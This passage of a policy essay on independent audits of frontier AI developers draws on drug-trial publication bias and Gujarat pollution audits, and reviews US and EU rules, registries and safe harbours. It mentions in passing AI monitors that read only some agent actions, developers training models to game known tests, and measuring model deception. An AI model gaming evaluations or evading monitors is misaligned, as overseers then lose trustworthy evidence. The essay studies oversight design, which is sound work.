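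The fee and the time the developer allows must both be enough to cover the work. A fee of 24,000 rupees covers only part of an audit that costs 40,000, and SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra were enough for only part of the work. An assigning body should therefore set a minimum period of access along with the fee.

Random back-checks also need few evaluators. One organisation could run the tests, and another could rescore a random fifth of the logs. The first wouldn't know which logs the second would pick, so it would have to score all of them carefully.

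In Gujarat, roughly 30% of the plants filed no audit in each year of the experiment, even though a plant that didn't file risked losing its water and electricity. Some had closed or disputed that the rules covered them, but others took the risk. If an AI developer can refuse an assigned evaluator without penalty, it can keep refusing until it gets one it likes.

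## Drug trials: laws that make unfavourable results public

The Gujarat reform got auditors to write more honest reports, but an honest report does the public little good if nobody publishes it. Medicine has had this problem for decades. Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. The United States still allows this but requires them to register the trials and report the results. The rules seem to have helped, but about 30% of the trials that very probably fall under them have no results on the public register, and by July 2026 the regulator had not fined anyone.

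### How a bad result disappears

Suppose a company runs two trials of an antidepressant, and the drug beats a placebo in only one. The company publishes an article about that trial and never gets round to writing up the other. Every sentence in the article is true, but a doctor who searches the journals will find only the successful trial.

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named this the "file drawer problem" in 1979. In his worst case, no treatment works. One trial in 20 appears to succeed by chance and gets into a journal, while the other 19 stay unpublished in file drawers.

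Some companies hide results deliberately. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* recounts how SmithKline Beecham concealed evidence that its antidepressant paroxetine didn't help adolescents and increased their suicidal thoughts. Till Bruckner of the Karolinska Institute in Sweden also thinks listed companies have a reason to hide bad news, but he says other results go unreported without anyone intending to hide them. If a company abandons a drug, the staff who ran the trial may move on before anyone writes up the results.

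A company can also publish a trial but change which result counts. The plan for a trial names a primary outcome, the measure that will decide whether the drug worked. Suppose a trial of a useless drug records ten outcomes, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. If they are independent, the chance of at least one apparent success is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

so the company has a 40% chance of finding something good to put at the top of the article. (Measures of depression tend to move together, so the real chance would be lower.) Researchers call this outcome switching. It can turn a negative trial into a positive article without a single false number.

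### The 74 antidepressant trials

Unpublished trials are hard to count, but Rosenthal and his co-authors found a way to do it using the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug can go on sale. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application, specify the methods in advance, and report the results using those methods. It also gives the agency the raw data, which FDA statisticians check.

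Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used FDA reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. They got some of the older reviews from colleagues who had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. For each trial, they searched the medical literature for a matching article, comparing the drug, doses, number of patients, length and lead investigator. If they found none, they asked the manufacturer whether one existed, sending a certified letter as the final step. They treated the first comparison with placebo reported in each article as its main result.

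| FDA's judgement | Trials | Article agreed with FDA | Article presented the trial as positive, against FDA's judgement | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 51 articles, 48 (94%) reported success, whereas the FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials (51%). In the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the drug had failed on its primary outcome. Nine omitted that result, and the other two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one.

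The articles also made the drugs look stronger. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's effect as the difference in average outcome between patients on the drug and patients on placebo, divided by the standard deviation. The average effect was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. For the trials that reached a journal, the FDA's figures gave 0.37. So about 0.06 of the exaggeration came from missing trials, and about 0.04 came from how the articles reported the others. The drugs still beat placebo on average.

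Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit articles or journals had rejected them. Doctors are misled either way, but the remedy depends on the cause, since a rule aimed only at companies won't help if editors reject negative results because they find them dull.

Nobody could do a similar count for AI evaluations today. Developers don't have to give any authority a complete list of the tests behind a release, so there is nothing to compare the system cards with.

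### What sponsors' contracts allowed

Some researchers couldn't have published a negative result even if a journal had wanted it. In the medical journal JAMA in 2006, Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues examined the protocols (detailed plans) of 44 company-initiated trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. Forty of the protocols restricted the researchers' right to publish. Half gave the sponsor ownership of the data, a right to approve the article, or both. None of the published articles mentioned the restrictions.

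For a 2016 paper in PLOS Medicine, Benjamin Kasenda and colleagues read a larger set of 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement, which ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 let the company review or reject an article. A company that reviews a draft can correct a wrong dose, or file for a patent before publication makes that impossible. If it can also reject the draft, or take as long as it likes to read it, the researchers need its consent to report that its drug failed.

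A protocol also doesn't show how often a sponsor used its power to stop an article. Researchers who know about that power may never submit a draft that the sponsor would want to stop.

### Registration first, then results

The US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials, in 2000, but researchers were slow to register trials at first. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it beforehand. The rule took effect in 2005, and registrations rose by 73% in five months, according to Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*.

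The editors had no power over a company that didn't want to publish. Their rule worked because a company had to register a trial before it knew the result. An unregistered success couldn't be published in a leading journal, so the company had a reason to register. If the drug then failed, outsiders could at least see that a trial had taken place. But the rule didn't require anyone to report the failure, and many journals that claimed to follow it kept publishing trials that researchers had registered late or not at all.

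Congress went further in 2007 with the FDA Amendments Act. It requires the organisation responsible for a covered trial to register it and to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion. The results are entered in a standard form on this government website, so they become public even if no journal editor is interested. The law excludes the earliest safety trials, known as Phase 1, and small feasibility studies of devices. By one 2021 estimate, it covers a little under a quarter of all clinical trials.

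A rule that took effect in January 2017 clarified who had to report and extended the duty to results for products the FDA had never approved. A company still seeking approval can delay reporting by submitting a certification. If an organisation doesn't comply, the FDA sends a warning called a pre-notice, reviews the record again, and may then issue a formal notice of noncompliance. An organisation that doesn't correct the problem within 30 days can face fines of up to $10,000 a day, loss of grant funding, and criminal prosecution, according to FDA slides.

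Turner and colleagues' 2022 paper compared the older antidepressants with four that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Of the 30 trials of the newer drugs, 15 were positive, and all of these appeared in journals as positive. Seven of the 15 negative trials (47%) appeared as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The 2022 paper counts the older trials slightly differently from the 2008 one.) Journals exaggerated the average effect by 0.05 for the newer drugs, half the 0.10 for the older ones.

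The paper also lists each trial's registry number, if it had one. Sorting the 15 negative trials that way gives a striking result:

| Negative trials of the newer drugs | Article reported a negative result | Article combined two trials into a positive result | No article |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a registry number (8) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Without one (7) | 1 | 0 | 6 |

All six negative trials that went unpublished lacked a registry number. But five of them tested the same drug, vilazodone, so one company's habits could explain much of the pattern. Turner and colleagues also point out that lawsuits and bad publicity had made companies more careful about antidepressants, so transparency might have improved without the new rules.

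Both trials in the combined article tested desvenlafaxine, and both failed. The company's article pooled them and used a different method from the planned one for patients who dropped out, which produced a significant benefit. The abstract reported that benefit, but the separate failures didn't appear until the fifth page of the results. Registration didn't prevent the switch in methods, which readers can find only by comparing the article with the original plan.

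### Ten notices and no fines

FDA (2026) found no results on ClinicalTrials.gov for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely required to report them. In March 2026 the agency sent reminders asking more than 2,200 companies and researchers, responsible for over 3,000 trials, to comply voluntarily. Some recipients may have done nothing wrong. Citeline, which sells information services to drug companies, warned that the mailing seemed to include trials with a valid delay or with results still under review.

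Late reporting is probably more common than missing results. The Good Men Project cites an analysis in which as many as 59% of covered trials missed the deadline.

The FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (April 2026). The eight recipients listed on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page included two individual doctors and none of the largest drug companies. The page's column for fines was empty in July. In October the agency sent two more notices, to Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Even if all ten notices had gone to the trials behind the March reminders, fewer than one in 300 of those trials would have received one.

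Even a company that expects the FDA to act has little reason to hurry. The agency generally intends to seek a fine only if an organisation hasn't acted within 30 days of a formal notice, according to the regulatory affairs society RAPS. A company can therefore wait for the notice, post the results three weeks later and pay nothing. If it holds out for another year, the maximum fine is about $3.65 million. A drug with sales of $1 billion a year would lose about $10 million in annual sales if a bad result drove away 1% of its customers.

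In 2024 the FDA answered a petition from the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, which had asked for more notices and for fines where appropriate. The agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but declined to commit to fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. Researchers at Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science track overdue trials because the FDA doesn't do so publicly. According to their tracker, the government could have collected over $5 billion in fines by 2022.

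Reminders may improve reporting with less effort than fines. TranspariMED (2026), a group that campaigns for trial reporting, says most of the institutions that got the March reminders had probably never heard from the FDA about this duty before. Nicholas DeVito of the Bennett Institute thinks that contacting them might scare enough of them into reporting. That seems right for a university hospital that forgot, but a reminder is less likely to sway a company that is protecting a profitable drug, because it already knows about the deadline.

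### The same sequence for an AI evaluation

Consider again the evaluator with a hundred hacking exercises, whose developer must delay a release if the model completes more than 30. A version of the drug rules for that test might run as follows:

1. On 1 March, before any testing, the evaluator files an entry with a registry that neither side controls. It records the model version, the question (what can this model do with its safety filters off?), the method (ten attempts at each exercise, scored by the number completed) and the planned dates. To identify the version, the developer supplies a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them.
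2. The evaluator tests the model from 8 to 19 March. If it changes the method, it adds the change and the reason to the entry.
3. On 1 April it sends its report to the developer and the registry at the same time. The developer has 30 days to point out mistakes and to request redactions on a short list of grounds, as Anthropic's agreement with METR already provides.
4. On 1 May the registry publishes the report, with the redactions marked and the developer's reply attached. It doesn't need permission from either side.
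5. If anyone stops the test early, the registry publishes a notice within two weeks. The notice says who stopped it, how many exercises the model had attempted and what reason each side gives.

The entry of 1 March makes outcome switching easy to see. The developer can still advertise that the model completed only 11 exercises with its filters on and one attempt at each. But readers can look up the entry and find that the test was supposed to have the filters off, and that the score was 38. Similarly, if there had been a separate entry for each of the 27 versions that Meta tried on Chatbot Arena, readers could have seen how many versions it tested to get its published score.

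The fourth step also reverses what happens if nobody acts. Under the US law, results stay hidden until the company posts them, so the FDA has to chase thousands of organisations. Under the fourth step, the registry already has the report and publishes it unless somebody intervenes. This works only if the evaluator sends its draft to the registry and the developer at the same time. Otherwise the developer could persuade the evaluator to keep revising it indefinitely.

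A 30-day comment period is too long if the model goes on sale on 10 April. The registry could publish the score and the test conditions on the day of release, and the full report when the period ends. The registry would also have to leave out minor tests, much as the drug law leaves out Phase 1 trials. A developer may test a model thousands of times during training, and an entry for each test would make the important ones hard to find. A sensible minimum would be to register every test by an outside evaluator and every test that a developer relies on to justify a release.

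The journal editors' experience suggests that evaluators could start requiring registration without a law. If the main evaluators agreed to do only registered tests, a developer that wanted an outside endorsement would have to accept registration before it knew the score. An agreement is easier to reach because there are few evaluators, but each depends on developers for access and might fear losing work to a rival that didn't require registration. The agreement also wouldn't cover most tests, because developers run those themselves.

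### Where AI differs from drugs

Unlike a drug company, an AI developer that reads the planned method can train its product to do well on the test. The registry should therefore keep the method sealed until testing ends, and publish only the date, the organisations and a cryptographic fingerprint of the sealed document. Anyone could later use the fingerprint to check that the evaluator hadn't changed the method. If the existence of an unreleased model is a trade secret, the registry could also keep the developer's name sealed until the model is released.

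Registration also suits planned tests better than open-ended searches. An evaluator trying to bypass a model's safeguards may notice something odd on the second day and spend the rest of the week on it. It would be foolish to hold her to a plan she wrote before seeing the model. She can still register the model version, the time available and the general aim, and label what she finds as exploratory. If she gets a surprising result after 500 tries, a second, registered test on new examples can show how often it happens.

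Publishing the full results of a drug trial rarely helps anyone hurt people, but publishing a complete report on a model's knowledge of toxins might. The evaluator should put dangerous details in a confidential annex from the beginning, so that nobody has to argue in a hurry about what to remove before the automatic publication date.

The hardest case is a model that its developer withdraws before release. The drug law rightly covers abandoned products, because patients took risks in the trial and another company might otherwise repeat it with a similar drug. The AI test involved no patients, and a developer that expects an embarrassing report about a withdrawn model might stop inviting evaluators to test early, when a warning is most useful. But the report may still be needed, because employees may keep using the model inside the company, thieves may copy it, and the developer may build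 its next model from it. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a notice when the model is withdrawn and the report a year later, or sooner if the developer puts the model, or one closely based on it, into use.

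## Laws that make AI developers admit evaluators

A registry can publish a test's results only if the developer allows the test, and no US federal law requires developers to allow it. Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo yearly audits from 2028. Two proposals in Congress would give auditors a right to see internal records, but developers would still choose their auditor. The European Commission can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model and can fine a developer that refuses them access.

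### What six companies promised at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

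Each company promised to monitor its models, to have an internal team check the monitoring, to work with an external auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent committee of its board receive the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the wording, under which the outsider has the narrow job of assessing whether the controls are "operating as intended". If a company designs its monitor to read one in every hundred of its agents' actions, and the monitor does so, the control is operating as intended, and the auditor doesn't have to ask whether one in a hundred is enough.

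The companies kept nearly all the other decisions. Each picks its own auditor, and the accord provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditor reports to the company's board, and nobody has promised to publish anything. CNBC (2026) reported that the signatories had left open who would pay the evaluators and how much access to give them. The accord isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

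In July 2023, many AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems in their systems. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that they had kept the pledge unevenly. Some paid people who found security flaws, but few protected researchers who studied model safety.

### What the states require

Several states passed laws on independent evaluation in 2026. The table follows a survey that Kalkar and colleagues made in October.

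| Law | Enacted | Who must undergo an evaluation | Who approves the evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No designated body |
| California SB 813 | September 2026 | Nobody | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | September 2026 | Nobody | Auditors register with the same agency by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | May 2026 | Nobody, but companies can volunteer | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five organisations |

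Illinois is the only one of these states that requires audits. They cover catastrophic risks, and the auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of frontier companies. The law doesn't designate a body to approve or assign auditors, so developers seem to be able to choose their own. An auditor with $5 million in revenue, including a $2 million fee from the developer it audits, would find it hard to claim independence from that developer. If Illinois interprets "financially independent" strictly, someone other than the developer may have to pay for the audit.

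California's SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a government licenses or designates to check AI systems. An organisation earns the designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. Anthropic backed both California bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day the governor signed them, according to CNBC. By supporting the bills, the companies accepted that a state agency could decide which evaluators count as independent, but they didn't commit to admitting any. If California later makes evaluation compulsory, it will already have a list of qualified evaluators.

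Connecticut gives companies a reason to volunteer for evaluation by letting those that pass use the result as evidence in their favour in a civil case. A business whose hiring software rejected someone unfairly might pay a good deal for that evidence. Unless the state assigns the evaluator, the business would also have a reason to pick the most lenient of the five, as banks did with credit rating agencies.

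### The proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward both federal proposals. The first, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is a discussion draft from June. The second is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the House referred to committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Fathom, a policy nonprofit that has promoted IVOs since 2025, helped draft the FRONTIER Act.

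The June draft would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the year before. For them, the process would work like this:

1. Within a year of the law's passage, and every six months after that, the developer retains an IVO licensed by CAISI.
2. The developer gives the IVO prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems that it reasonably needs. The developer can set security and confidentiality rules, if it tailors them narrowly, and the IVO must describe any important limit on access in its report.
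3. The IVO reports to CAISI's director on whether the developer follows its own safety framework, whether its safeguards are adequate, and what it should fix.
4. Within 30 days of the audit, the developer sends the director a summary of the findings and its response. The IVO adds a signed opinion on whether the response is good enough.
5. If the IVO later learns that one of its findings no longer holds, it must tell the director within seven days. The developer then has another seven days to respond.

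The developer can respond to the report but has no power to approve or block it. That is better than the terms Anthropic gives new evaluators, under which their reports need Anthropic's approval. The director can also order an extra audit to reproduce a finding, which would work like the back-checks in Gujarat.

The public would see very little of the audit findings. Audit reports that CAISI holds would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and CAISI would publish only periodic summaries of findings across all developers. A reader might learn that two companies had weak controls against model theft, but not which two. State attorneys general could ask to receive the full reports, so at least some people outside the administration that controls CAISI could read them.

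Another clause might block publication of even the summaries. It bars anyone from publishing information that a company or nonprofit gives CAISI in the course of CAISI's duties unless that organisation consents, and it bars any government from using the information to regulate the organisation. Reviewing audit reports is one of those duties, so a developer's lawyers could argue that the clause covers the reports. The drafters probably didn't intend this, since they also require CAISI to publish summaries and refer violations for enforcement. Congress could easily settle the question by adding an exception.

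#### Checking compliance and checking whether it is enough

The FRONTIER Act divides developers into two groups according to their revenue and spending over the previous three years.

| Group | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | What the developer must arrange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
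| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The yearly audit, plus assessments by a licensed IVO of whether its safeguards are adequate |

The two kinds of review can lead to different results. In the earlier example of the hundred hacking exercises, a developer's framework might delay a release only if a model completes more than 60. A model that completes 55 would pass the compliance audit, but an IVO would have to ask whether 60 was a sensible limit.

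The bill would let the government raise the thresholds for coverage by regulation, but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

IVOs under either proposal would also have to apply an awkward definition. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. Suppose an IVO estimates a one-in-10,000 chance that a model will help someone kill 10,000 people in a year. The expected loss is one life:

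$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 10{,}000 = 1$$

If the developer forecasts that the model will speed up medical research and save 100 lives a year, the model passes easily. The IVO can test the safeguards, but it has no good way to check the forecast. A developer that expected a poor result could make its forecast more optimistic instead of improving the safeguards.

#### The price of refusing

Under the June draft, a developer that hired no IVO, or refused one access, would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The FRONTIER Act sets the same maximum for violations of its rules on frameworks and reporting (Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). That maximum is a hundred times the daily fine for hiding the results of a drug trial.

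The fine would still burden some companies far more than others. A year of refusal, counted as one violation, would cost up to $365 million. That is 73% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, but only 0.7%, or less than three days' sales, for one that takes in $50 billion. The biggest developers should worry more about an injunction, which the US attorney general could seek under the same section of the draft, because a company that defies a court order can't treat the fine as a cost of doing business.

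The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. A developer might open its records to show that its model shouldn't be suspended. But CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on a similar decision about Anthropic's models this year.

### A compulsory audit by an auditor of the developer's choice

Both federal proposals, and apparently the Illinois law, require a developer to hire an auditor but let the developer choose which one. The FRONTIER Act explicitly allows the developer to pay for its compliance audit. An IVO that writes a harsh report might therefore lose its client, because the developer can hire a different auditor next time.

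An applicant for the licence would have to disclose its funding sources and demonstrate its independence from the AI industry. That test is stricter than the one for compliance auditors, which only forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. Like AEF-1, it would let the developer's rival own part of the auditor. But strict ownership rules do little to stop an evaluator from going easy on a developer to win its next contract. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep the developers' business. A licensed evaluator with one big client would have the same incentive, but would have to weigh the fee against the risk of losing its licence.

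The July bill did improve one of the licensing rules. Under the June draft, CAISI had to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, even if the IVO had warned the developer and been ignored. Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO keeps its licence if it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which gives evaluators a good reason to report the problems they find.

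Congress could do more to protect IVOs' independence while developers still pay them. It could make each appointment last three years and require a developer to explain to the government why it wanted to dismiss an IVO early. A government office could also assign an IVO to each developer, as the Senate once proposed for credit ratings. Ending developers' payments to their own IVOs would require a common fund, and Anthropic has said it thinks money for evaluators should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

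A licence gives the government power over evaluators too. The FRONTIER Act would put an under secretary, appointed by the commerce secretary, in charge of licences. An administration that disliked a report could look for grounds to revoke the evaluator's licence. It could also license nobody. The June draft has no exception for that case, so developers would still have to hire a licensed evaluator when none existed. Expert panels would advise on licences but couldn't overrule the under secretary. Letting evaluators appeal to a court would help, as would a deadline for deciding applications.

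#### Can employees speak freely to an auditor?

Access to staff helps evaluators little if the staff are afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputed their account. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

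The June draft would give an IVO a right of access to a developer's personnel, but its whistleblower section protects only people who report a violation of federal law to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or someone within the company. An engineer who told an IVO that her team had switched off a monitor might have no protection, especially if switching it off broke no law. Congress could fix this by adding licensed evaluators to that list and protecting any truthful answer to their questions.

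### Europe's own experts

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself, without relying on an auditor that the developer hired. It can do this when the developer's documents don't show whether it is complying with the law, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint experts to do the work, but they must be independent of AI developers. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, and can ask for source code.

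Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could have to pay €1.5 billion. For the largest developers, this is a much bigger threat than a fine of $1 million a day. The Act let the Commission start imposing these fines in August 2026.

In an Article 92 evaluation, the developer doesn't control the choice of expert or the method. But the article doesn't require regular evaluations. The Commission has to decide to start each one, and it may hesitate to do so against a large American company during a trade dispute. The US drug regulator's record on fines suggests that such a power can go unused for years. The article also doesn't require the Commission to publish what its experts find.

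Routine evaluation comes from the Code of Practice, a 2025 document that developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint one, but it must then take the extra uncertainty into account.

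Both exceptions seem reasonable. A slightly smaller version of an old model, for example, doesn't need a month of outside testing. But the developer makes the first judgement about whether a new model is as safe as the old one, using its own tests. The second exception could reward a developer for offering poor terms, because if evaluators turn down four days of access and a strict confidentiality agreement, the developer could report that it had found nobody. The AI Office could guard against this by asking to see the terms offered. Developers can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, and show in another way that they comply with the law.

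### Who decides what the evaluator may see

Giving evaluators a legal right to whatever they "reasonably" need will lead to arguments about what is reasonable. Under the June draft, a developer and an IVO that disagreed might end up in court, and a model could be on sale for a year before a judge ruled.

Europe has a quicker procedure for social media. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, approved researchers can get data from the largest online platforms to study the risks they create. A researcher applies to a national regulator and must show that she is independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure, and needs the data she requests. She must also promise to publish her results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the request to the platform, which has 15 days to object. The platform can object only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that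 handing it over would seriously endanger security or confidential information, and it must propose an alternative. The regulator then decides within another 15 days.

The requirement to propose an alternative is especially useful. Suppose an AI evaluator wants three months of logs showing what a developer's agents did inside the company, and the developer objects that the logs contain customers' data. Under these rules, the developer would also have to propose another way to give the evaluator the information. It might offer a random tenth of the logs with names removed, or let the evaluator search all of them in a locked room. The regulator would then decide whether the offer was enough for the evaluator to answer its question.

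Kalkar and colleagues, who work for evaluation organisations, propose something similar for AI. Before testing, the evaluator writes a plan that lists its question, its methods and the evidence it needs. An oversight body checks that the request is proportionate to the risk. If the developer still objects, a neutral arbitrator makes a final and binding decision. This process also restrains the evaluator. For example, an evaluator testing whether a company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice can't demand to see the company's training methods out of curiosity.

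A separate process would handle disputes about findings. The developer would have a fixed period to correct mistakes, fix problems or contest the conclusions. If the two sides still disagreed, a second evaluator not involved in the original work would review the technical question. This idea comes from Britain's financial regulator, which can order an independent expert to review a firm. The developer could comment on the findings but not veto them, and any point still in dispute would stay visible in the record.

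Even a binding decision can't produce records that don't exist, and a developer can comply slowly or badly. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's auditor general examined software used by the state's unemployment agency. The agency depended on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for the data, and its failure to provide credible, complete and timely data hampered the audits that followed. An AI evaluator could have the same problem at a hospital that uses another company's chatbot, so Kalkar and colleagues want developers to have a duty to supply information to evaluators of other companies' products.

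They also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding. Otherwise a developer can gain by withholding evidence. Suppose two of a developer's ten safeguards are broken. If it hides the records for those two, an evaluator that reports only passes and failures will write that all eight safeguards it examined passed. With a third category, the report would read "eight passed, two not shown". A law could then treat the two as failures until the developer produced the records. Some gaps will be innocent, such as a log that nobody kept, so developers should have time to rerun the test before any penalty.

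The public should also be able to read part of the report. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the developer and the oversight body receive everything, while the public gets a short statement in a fixed form with the version tested, the overall result and the limits of the test. This would be a large improvement on the June draft's summaries, because readers could at least tell which company had failed.

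### Researchers who have no agreement

Most people who find faults in AI models use ordinary accounts, without a licence or a contract with the developer. A researcher who tries to get round a model's safeguards usually breaks the terms of service, so the developer could close her account or sue her. Stanford HAI reviewed seven major developers and found that, as of early 2025, none fully protected this kind of research. The rules for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini didn't allow outsiders to bypass safeguards, even to look for threats to national security.

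A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who do such research in good faith. It has to cover both lawsuits and account bans. A researcher protected only from lawsuits can still lose her account partway through a test if the developer's software flags her as an attacker, and then she can't finish the test and nobody can repeat it. Companies' own policies and the US Department of Justice already give some protection to researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for the same protection for AI research.

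Developers can reasonably worry that criminals will claim to be researchers. But a safe harbour doesn't require a developer to switch off any safeguard or answer any question it would otherwise refuse. It could also protect only people who register their names beforehand and report dangerous flaws privately first. An account holder who then sold a working attack would lose the protection.

Developers that sign Europe's Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against independent outside evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not misuse private data, deliberately disrupt the service or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's procedure for reporting flaws, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The developer chooses which evaluators to accept under criteria it publishes, so a critic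 with an ordinary account may not be covered.

Under a safe harbour, a developer can't decide who examines its released model. If a licensed auditor was too lenient with its client, a student with a $20 subscription may find what the auditor left out. A safe harbour doesn't give anyone access to unreleased models or a company's internal logs.

### Objections

Developers' fear of losing trade secrets is a better argument against voluntary access than against a legal duty to admit evaluators. A company that volunteers takes a risk that its rivals avoid, whereas a law makes every large competitor take the same risk. The law can also make an evaluator that leaks secrets lose its licence or face penalties in court.

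The security risk is harder to dismiss, because compulsory audits create more copies of dangerous information. Under the June draft, the developer and the IVO would both keep each unredacted report for at least five years, and CAISI and any state attorney general who opted in would also receive it. If 20 did, 23 organisations would hold a description of a leading developer's weaknesses. Some state offices may be easier to break into than the developer. Congress could reduce the danger by letting the extra readers view the reports only on a secure federal system, without downloading them.

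Critics can also point out that the science isn't ready. Researchers don't agree on how to measure whether a model would deceive its developers, and an official pass could reassure people more than it should. The June draft adds to this worry by protecting licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits if a catastrophe happens. Few nonprofits would certify anything without that protection, because one mistake could bankrupt them, but with it a careless evaluator would mainly risk losing its licence.

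Much useful auditing doesn't require new science. An auditor can check whether the developer ran the tests it promised, whether the model it tested was the one it released, and whether anyone turned off a safeguard. Laws could require these checks now and, as methods improve, also require auditors to judge whether safeguards are adequate. Every important section of the June draft would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. That would at least make Congress reconsider those sections, but it would leave time for only about four rounds of audits.

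The shortage of evaluators is serious in the short run. METR has six people at Anthropic. Teams of that size at six developers would take 36 people, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. Training more evaluators will take years, and Kalkar and colleagues cite a concern that current evaluators share the developers' social circles and views about which risks matter. They suggest testing evaluators' skills independently, as forensic laboratories do. An examiner could, for instance, plant a flaw in a practice model and see who finds it. More money should also help. Vals AI, which tests models on professional tasks, raised $40 million and grew from eight employees to about 30 this year. Illinois has given the field until 2028, which seems about right for compliance audits but optimistic for anything more ambitious.

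Finally, developers complain that each state will require a different audit. A company might need one auditor whom Illinois considers financially independent and another designated by California, and have to explain the same model to both. OpenAI has said it would rather have the federal government require the assessments. States could solve much of this by accepting each other's audits. Congress could also override state laws. The FRONTIER Act would displace new state duties on auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting, according to BillTrack50, and that would probably include the Illinois audits.

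One national audit would be cheaper than several, and probably better if it came with the June draft's rights of access. But the June draft would block state laws on the development of AI models as soon as it passed, and give developers up to a year to hire their first IVO. If the commerce secretary then issued few licences, Illinois would have lost its audits before anyone was doing the federal ones. Congress could avoid that gap by letting each state's audit law stand until the first federal reports arrive.

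## A compulsory fee on developers, paid into a common fund

Under the Illinois law and both proposals in Congress, a developer would apparently continue to hire and pay its own auditor. A law could instead require every large developer to pay a fee, set by a published formula, to a separate body that hires the evaluators. A developer that disliked a report would still have to pay, and it couldn't hire a more lenient evaluator next time.

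Governments already run two levies that work partly like this. US companies pay for the regulator that supervises their auditors, and large online platforms pay the European Commission to supervise them. Companies can't escape either levy by threatening to leave. But politicians have used the US levy to put pressure on the regulator, and companies that make a loss pay nothing under the European one.

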